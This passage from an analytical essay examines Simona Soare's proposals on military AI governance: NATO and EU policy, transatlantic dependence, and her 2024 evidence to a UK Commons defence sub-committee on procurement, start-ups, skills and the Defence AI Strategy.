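NATO has since adopted part of this programme. Its first AI strategy, from October 2021, aims to integrate AI "in an interoperable way" and in accordance with international law. NATO also adopted six principles of responsible use that year. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), these strongly reflect five principles that the Pentagon had adopted a year earlier. European governments agreed to the NATO principles but worked largely from an American template, so they had a smaller part in writing them than Soare had in mind.

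In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO demands testing facilities that can determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles. It also calls it vital to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible" where they apply. These demands will conflict whenever a system is useful before its testing is finished.

In 2020 Germany, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, proposed common European norms for using AI in military operations and for exporting weapons that contain it. Soare reports in *Algorithmic Power?* that the effort produced no results because other member states opposed it.

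Principles also do little if nobody can tell whether a system meets them. In Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*, Soare says that the UK was clear from the beginning about its "human-centric and ethical approach", but that its principles need to become "quantifiable and measurable". This is probably her most useful suggestion on governance. For example, a rule that humans stay in control could become a minimum time for reviewing each proposed target and a limit on how many targets one operator handles in an hour. The numbers might be wrong at first, but trials could reveal that. Other principles are harder to quantify. Deciding whether the military value of a strike justifies the likely harm to civilians takes judgement, and a score could make that judgement look more certain than it is.

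Her NATO panel on AI safety and assurance would be well suited to developing such measures. Lancaster University's research page lists no publication from the panel among her selected outputs.

### The EU's part

In her 2021 RSIS commentary, Soare called for a new approach to "techno-diplomacy", in which the EU links its AI policies at home to its dealings with other countries, including on computer processors, 5G networks, data and cloud services. The EU would then take a leading part in human-centric governance of AI, including the ethics and law of military use. She wrote that it needed a clear offer of technology and a coherent message to do this.

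The EU and NATO had held only two exchanges about their AI strategies since 2018, and Soare said rigid divisions between institutions obstructed deeper cooperation. ECFR also raises a question of motive, because many EU policymakers hope that ethical AI will give European products a commercial advantage, an advantage that would disappear if the United States adopted the same ethics.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, doesn't help much either, because it exempts military systems. In 2020 Soare expected much to depend on the EU's work on AI regulation, standards and ethics, so she concluded that military AI belonged within EU–NATO cooperation. But *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* points out that the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which Soare cites, already excluded military AI.

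Lawyers told Tech Policy Press that the exemption ends and the Act applies as soon as anyone uses a military system for civilian purposes, even briefly. Critics say this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military AI lacks governance, arguing that procurement, certification and operational standards are already "de facto mandatory".

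That fairly answers the charge that no rules exist, but it leaves enforcement to national governments. Once a project ends, no EU institution has the authority to track AI that the European Defence Fund has paid for. One project the fund supports is FaRADAI, an 18-million-euro effort to develop AI for military settings where data are scarce. The EU cannot check whether armed forces later use such a system in the human-centric way that Soare wants Europe to promote abroad.

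### Is cooperation with Washington still a necessity?

Soare bases her proposals on the premise that Europe has a strategic need to cooperate with the United States on modernising its forces digitally. Her main reason is that Washington's continued commitment to defend Europe depends partly on European forces being able to fight alongside American ones. In 2021 she expected the Biden administration to make faster and more ambitious cooperation possible. Two years later, she and her colleagues wrote that a transatlantic gap in software-defined defence "has already emerged", but that Europeans could still close it.

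Transatlantic politics have since become much worse. An EUISS analysis from October 2025 concluded that the second Trump administration had undermined the foundations of transatlantic trust. Spatafora (2026), in *The Union, the Star and the Eagle*, advises the EU to strengthen its ties with NATO while hedging against transatlantic tensions. Calcara and Meyers foresee a drift into "managed interdependence", in which the two sides bargain case by case and one has more leverage than the other. They think a grand agreement on AI is out of reach for now and would start with older types of chip, where the two sides' interests are closer. Sus, in *Functional Adaptation Without Much Love*, is less pessimistic, expecting the partnership to muddle through despite deep mistrust, partly because each side still depends on the other.

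These assessments cast doubt on whether Washington is a reliable partner. That weakens Soare's hopes for cooperation more than her premise, because Europe could still need Washington even if it were unreliable.

The Jacques Delors Institute's *The digital divide in armaments* (2025) is a more direct challenge. It presents the spread of digital weapons as an opportunity for Europe, because common software can connect equipment of different makes and so make Europe's many types of tank and aircraft less of a handicap. The institute thinks this helps explain how well Ukraine's army has fought with weapons from so many donors. Connected systems could also encourage governments to specialise and to build air defence or intelligence together. The institute recognises the risk of greater dependence, since the F-35 gives its manufacturer access to sensitive data and control over the keys needed to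 use the aircraft. It suggests a fund, backed by public borrowing, for a sovereign military cloud and other critical technologies.

Who supplies the connecting software determines whether this opportunity reduces dependence. American companies can offer it now. European forces that buy it would work together better but become more dependent in the way Soare described. A European version would take longer. If American forces could not connect to it, the result would be what the GLOBSEC US Foundation calls "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO and the EU build incompatible defence AI.

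European projects take so long that Soare's premise will probably hold into the 2030s. But Europeans who buy American systems should now make sure, through contracts and technical design, that their forces can keep operating if Washington withholds data, updates or chips, a safeguard Soare did not propose in 2020.

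## Her 2024 evidence to Parliament on AI in British defence

Britain had the largest digital defence budget of the six European countries Soare compared in 2023, so it should be among the best placed to avoid such dependence. On 20 February 2024 she told a sub-committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee why the money was achieving less than it could. James Black of RAND Europe, a research organisation, and Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, gave evidence with her.

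### Where the money goes

In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Soare put British spending on digital capabilities for defence at £4.5 billion, of which almost £1 billion was for AI. Her team estimated that France and Germany each spent half as much on defence AI. She said that a lot of the British digital budget goes on maintaining and upgrading existing systems, while Estonia, which digitalised more recently, can put more of its money into new capabilities. She wanted MPs to find out what the existing budget paid for and look for savings in it, as well as asking whether it should grow.

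The total is close to the £4.4 billion in her earlier research, but the AI figure is less certain. The consultancies KBR and Frazer-Nash told the same inquiry that Britain's whole military AI sector was worth about £285 million in 2023, according to the inquiry's report, the Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). Both numbers could be right if much of the spending goes to government laboratories, foreign suppliers or AI inside larger programmes. However, Soare said that some of her estimates rested on the number of AI programmes the ministry was running. Stringer complained at the same hearing that people were adding AI buzzwords to programmes they had been running for years, which a count of programmes would include.

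### Start-ups that can't wait

Soare told MPs that Britain has no separate defence AI industry. Private companies develop most AI for general use, so the ministry's choice of suppliers depends on the health of the whole AI sector. She counted under 3,500 companies in that sector. Between 75 and 80% were start-ups or other small firms, and 80% of the companies were in the south and south-east. Only about one start-up in five or six survives more than four years. If the armed forces suddenly needed much more AI, they would depend on companies that might fail before their contracts ended.

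Her count of companies is about right, since official figures given to the inquiry ranged from 3,170 to 3,713. She gave no source for the survival rate, which the Committee later rounded down to "fewer than one in five". She also hoped a "cyber corridor" in the north of England would spread the industry and bring suppliers closer to military units, and said this would need government support. Lancaster University is investing in the initiative, as she told the MPs, so her employer could benefit from that support.

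Soare told Parliament that when officials hear of a promising start-up, they usually enter it in an Excel file, where it stays until a suitable programme comes along. This can take months, and a start-up needs at least £25,000 a month to keep operating. If the ministry takes five months to get in touch, the company has spent £125,000 and, she said, has quite likely gone out of business. A first-round award of about 50,000 euros, typical of the European competitions she studied in 2023, would cover less than two months of those costs.

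The company would have had to pay its staff the £125,000 even without the delay, but until defence becomes a customer, the money must come from investors or civilian customers. The wait can also be longer than five months. Stringer described a friend who expected to need a couple of years to get through to the ministry and needed more than four. At £25,000 a month, four years would cost £1.2 million, and by then, on Soare's figures, at least four in five start-ups have failed.

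Soare didn't expect the ministry to approach every start-up itself, which would take too much time and staff. Jesse Norman, one of the MPs, suggested that for object recognition it would be mad to go to anyone but a 27-year-old in a small specialist company. She agreed that the newest technology was more likely to come from such companies, but that technology still has to work as part of a larger system. Prime contractors already form partnerships with small firms. A small firm is now more likely to reach the ministry through an accelerator, a support programme run by a prime or a private investor, than on its own. She wanted the ministry to make more use of these arrangements.

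Most of the ministry's spending with small and medium-sized firms already goes through primes. In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) of 19 March, when a minister and officials answered the same MPs, the ministry reported spending £1.52 billion directly with these firms in 2021–22 and about £4.2 billion more, nearly three-quarters of the total, through primes. These figures cover all kinds of defence work. Sir Jeremy Quin, a former procurement minister, asked whether primes treated the smaller firms fairly, and the minister conceded that experiences would be mixed. Soare's proposal could bring start-ups in sooner, but it would also give more power to companies whose business model, as she acknowledged, suits the procurement system she wants to change.

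### The Defence AI Strategy

The ministry published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. Its four objectives were to make defence "AI-ready", adopt AI quickly and on a large scale, strengthen the British industry, and shape AI development worldwide.

Soare complained that the strategy had no clear measures of success. She said its only milestones were bureaucratic, such as having an implementation plan or a set of readiness guidelines within a year. Officials can meet those without giving any unit a working AI system. The implementation plan might contain better measures, but the ministry had not published it. The strategy also had no timetable for building skills, and work on the "enablers" of AI, such as data, was falling behind.

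She would start by asking front-line commanders how many real AI projects they were running, how flexible their funding was and how close they were to a usable capability. Black similarly said that the ministry was comfortable counting the money it had spent and the teams it had set up, but less good at finding out whether they had the intended effect.

Soare also thought "AI-ready" was too weak a goal. She said that if the forces had achieved only that after ten years, they would be "so far behind the eight ball". The ministry judges readiness by whether an organisation has usable data, computing power, suitable models and the right skills. A force could meet all these criteria and still have little AI in service, so her objection is fair. Her ten-year timescale is more doubtful, because in 2023 the ministry had promised to set targets for AI readiness by 2025, and the ten-year plan that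 the Defence Committee describes belongs to the separate National AI Strategy of 2021.

Gavin Robinson, another MP, asked whether the strategy needed an urgent refresh, since armies in Ukraine were already using what it called future AI. Stringer replied that a refreshed version would always be "behind the drag curve". At a conference in May 2023, a friend who was an AI expert had told him that the cost of training a model had fallen from $10 million that January to $1,000. When Stringer rang to check the figures before giving a talk two weeks later, the friend said it was down to $600. The last figure probably refers to Stanford's Alpaca, which adapted a model that Meta had already trained, so it understates the cost of training one from scratch. But the strategy was slow, and Stringer recognised whole paragraphs in it from work his team had done in 2018.

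Soare expected a refresh eventually but wanted implementation to come first, and Black agreed that the ministry didn't lack strategy. Stringer didn't want a new document soon either. He doubted that published strategies could ever keep up, so he wanted to change how the ministry buys and develops products. Soare thought a strategy could still set benchmarks for leaders to meet. Her argument is better because a good measure lasts longer than a list of technologies. For example, the number of units that use AI in exercises would be as informative in 2026 as in 2022.

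They also differed on how fast the ministry has to be. Black said it need not match the most agile company in Silicon Valley, only "be faster than the other guy". Soare put more weight on the harm done by delay itself. In her view, time wasted in procurement is lost capability, and a potential adversary might get to the technology first and learn what it can do from a cheap demonstrator. Even Black's standard is demanding. Stringer noted that a drone in Ukraine works for only a few weeks before the enemy learns to defeat it, so a ministry that takes five months to contact a start-up would miss several rounds of adaptation.

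### Her proposals and the numbers behind them

Small firms told Soare that they couldn't tell what the ministry wanted or whom to approach. She proposed a clearer "demand signal", with the ministry explaining the problems it needs to solve and encouraging companies to compete on solutions. Black thought this would also correct a habit of specifying the solution too early. For example, a requirement for an aircraft of a certain size and speed excludes companies that could do the job without one.

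She also wanted the ministry to attract more private money. Investors avoid expensive hardware but like software and AI, so the state could concentrate its spending on the hardware. She suggested this approach for the Global Combat Air Programme, the fighter Britain is developing with Italy and Japan. She said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit attracts about 30 billion dollars of private capital for programmes worth at least one billion, while Britain and its European partners attract "about 300 million at best" for every billion they spend.

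These are spoken estimates, and she named no source for them. If she meant 30 billion dollars for each billion of public money, the American rate would be 100 times the European one. A gap that large suggests the two figures measure different things. The American total might, for example, include everything investors put into companies with a Pentagon contract, much of which they would have invested anyway. Small firms made a more modest claim to Stringer, that they could raise five pounds for every pound from the ministry, but those firms wanted the contracts. Soare's estimate that public research spending on digital technology returns 0.5% is even harder to use, because she didn't say what counted as a return.

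She also said that Chinese companies had "infiltrated" about 80% of the lower levels of American defence supply chains, citing from memory a Pentagon-sponsored study by the data company Govini. She added that the European Commission had found the EU to be 100% dependent on China for some key elements of its defence supply chains. The claim about the EU is plausible for certain materials, since the Commission has reported that China supplies all of the EU's heavy rare earths. The American claim depends on what "infiltrated" means, because a supply chain with one Chinese maker of screws is much easier to repair than one in which only a Chinese company can refine a vital metal. Soare knew of no comparable British study and suggested one to find single points of failure, which would distinguish between these two cases.

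She proposed bringing AI specialists into defence for four to six years and then letting them return to industry, instead of hoping to keep them for a whole career. Universities also needed to know how many people to train. Industry might ask for 25,000 within a year, she said, but nobody outside the ministry could tell whether the ministry wanted AI skills in 3% of the force or 20%. Nationality further limits who can be chosen, and on some defence projects her team had to pass over the best candidate because that person was Chinese.

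Her last proposal was to scale AI "horizontally", so that a tool that works for the army, navy or air force can spread to the other two. The ministry tends to buy a fixed quantity of a product for one purpose. Soare wanted the three services to agree on technology that can exchange data from the start. Stringer gave the best evidence for this when he said his staff had found two senior officers in the same headquarters, who were friends, each unaware that the other was working on the same problem.

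### What the ministry answered

On 19 March Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the sub-committee, asked how the ministry measured success. James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, said the most important measure was better results, such as deadlier equipment that is more likely to survive. At the Yeovilton air base, for example, AI was helping to maintain Wildcat helicopters so that more of them could fly. He thought the ministry could monitor this at one base, but said doing so across defence was "not straightforward". The number of available helicopters is the sort of measure Soare had asked for, and adding it to the strategy would have been a reasonable start.

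Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior official, relied more on milestones, telling the Defence Sub-Committee that defence had met 93% of those in its digital strategy during the previous year. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what the milestones were. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had concluded in February 2023 that the ministry was struggling to deliver its largest digital programmes. The ministry had also missed its 2022 target for cloud computing at the "secret" level. Lincoln said that a system on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but that the ministry was still looking for a commercial provider.

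The most useful answer for small firms was about Commercial X, a team that simplifies purchasing. Once a company wins a contract through it, the ministry can order up to £50 million of further work without a full new procurement. That could help a start-up cross the valley of death, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first contract. Lincoln added that the ministry's Defence AI Centre was in contact with about 500 companies. Even if all of them were British AI firms, they would make up only about one in seven of the country's total.

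There was some progress on skills. Specialists in certain civilian grades could now earn up to £18,000 extra. About 40 senior leaders were taking a digital course, though only one of its first six sessions had covered AI.

### The Committee's report and what followed

The July 2024 general election interrupted the inquiry, and a newly elected Defence Committee published the report in January 2025. The committee left the ethics of autonomous weapons to an earlier House of Lords report, so it did not use Soare's views on Britain's human-centred approach. The MPs found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it did. They judged the strategy's ambitions appropriate but found no clear plan for achieving them.

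The report names Soare in ten paragraphs of its discussion, and several recommendations resemble her evidence.

| Soare's evidence | What the Committee concluded or recommended | Credit to her in the report |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy has no measures of success, and its implementation plan is secret | An action plan with measures for each objective | Named on the secret plan; companies and another expert also criticised the lack of targets |
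| "AI-ready" is too weak a goal | The ministry should aim to be "AI-native" | None |
| Nobody knows what skills the ministry needs | A survey of skills and shortages | A footnote to her answer |
| Britain should look for single points of failure in supply chains | A survey of weaknesses in digital infrastructure | Named on foreign dependence, but not on the survey |
| Specialists should join for four to six years | Schemes for moving between defence and civilian jobs | Named, among several witnesses |
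| Programmes should attract more private capital | A clearer signal to investors | None |

Soare's influence is easiest to trace on skills. The Defence Committee cites only her answer for its statement that the ministry was unclear about its needs, and its recommendation follows from that statement. On "AI-native", the MPs reasoned that readiness is a moving target, which was not the reason she gave. Stringer has at least as strong a claim to influence. He suggested making the Chief of the Defence Staff responsible for AI, and the Committee recommended that the Chief lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it. The report also repeats Soare's estimate that Britain spends twice as much on defence AI as France or Germany, but her testimony is its only source, so it doesn't confirm the figure.

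Lewell-Buck presented the findings to the Commons on 13 January (Hansard, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). When Julian Lewis, another MP, asked whether the ministry had specialists able to judge proposals for new weapons, she replied that "we still do not have a clear picture" of its work on AI. Soare's complaint about transparency therefore still applied after a year of questions from Parliament.

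The Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) came out on 4 April 2025, and the inquiry closed that September. In its Spring Statement of March 2025, the government had already promised to spend at least 10% of the defence equipment budget on new technologies, including drones and AI, and to protect £400 million for a new body, UK Defence Innovation. This should help with the shortage of scale-up funding that the Committee had identified. But both promises only set amounts to spend, while Soare and Black had asked for measures of what the spending achieves.

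The Ministry of Defence also tightened its internal rules with a policy on dependable AI in November 2024. According to the ministry, each part of defence has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI under the policy. These officers make sure that their organisation has processes to show it has considered the ministry's ethical principles. The Committee noted that the policy gives detailed guidance on managing risk but makes little mention of pace.
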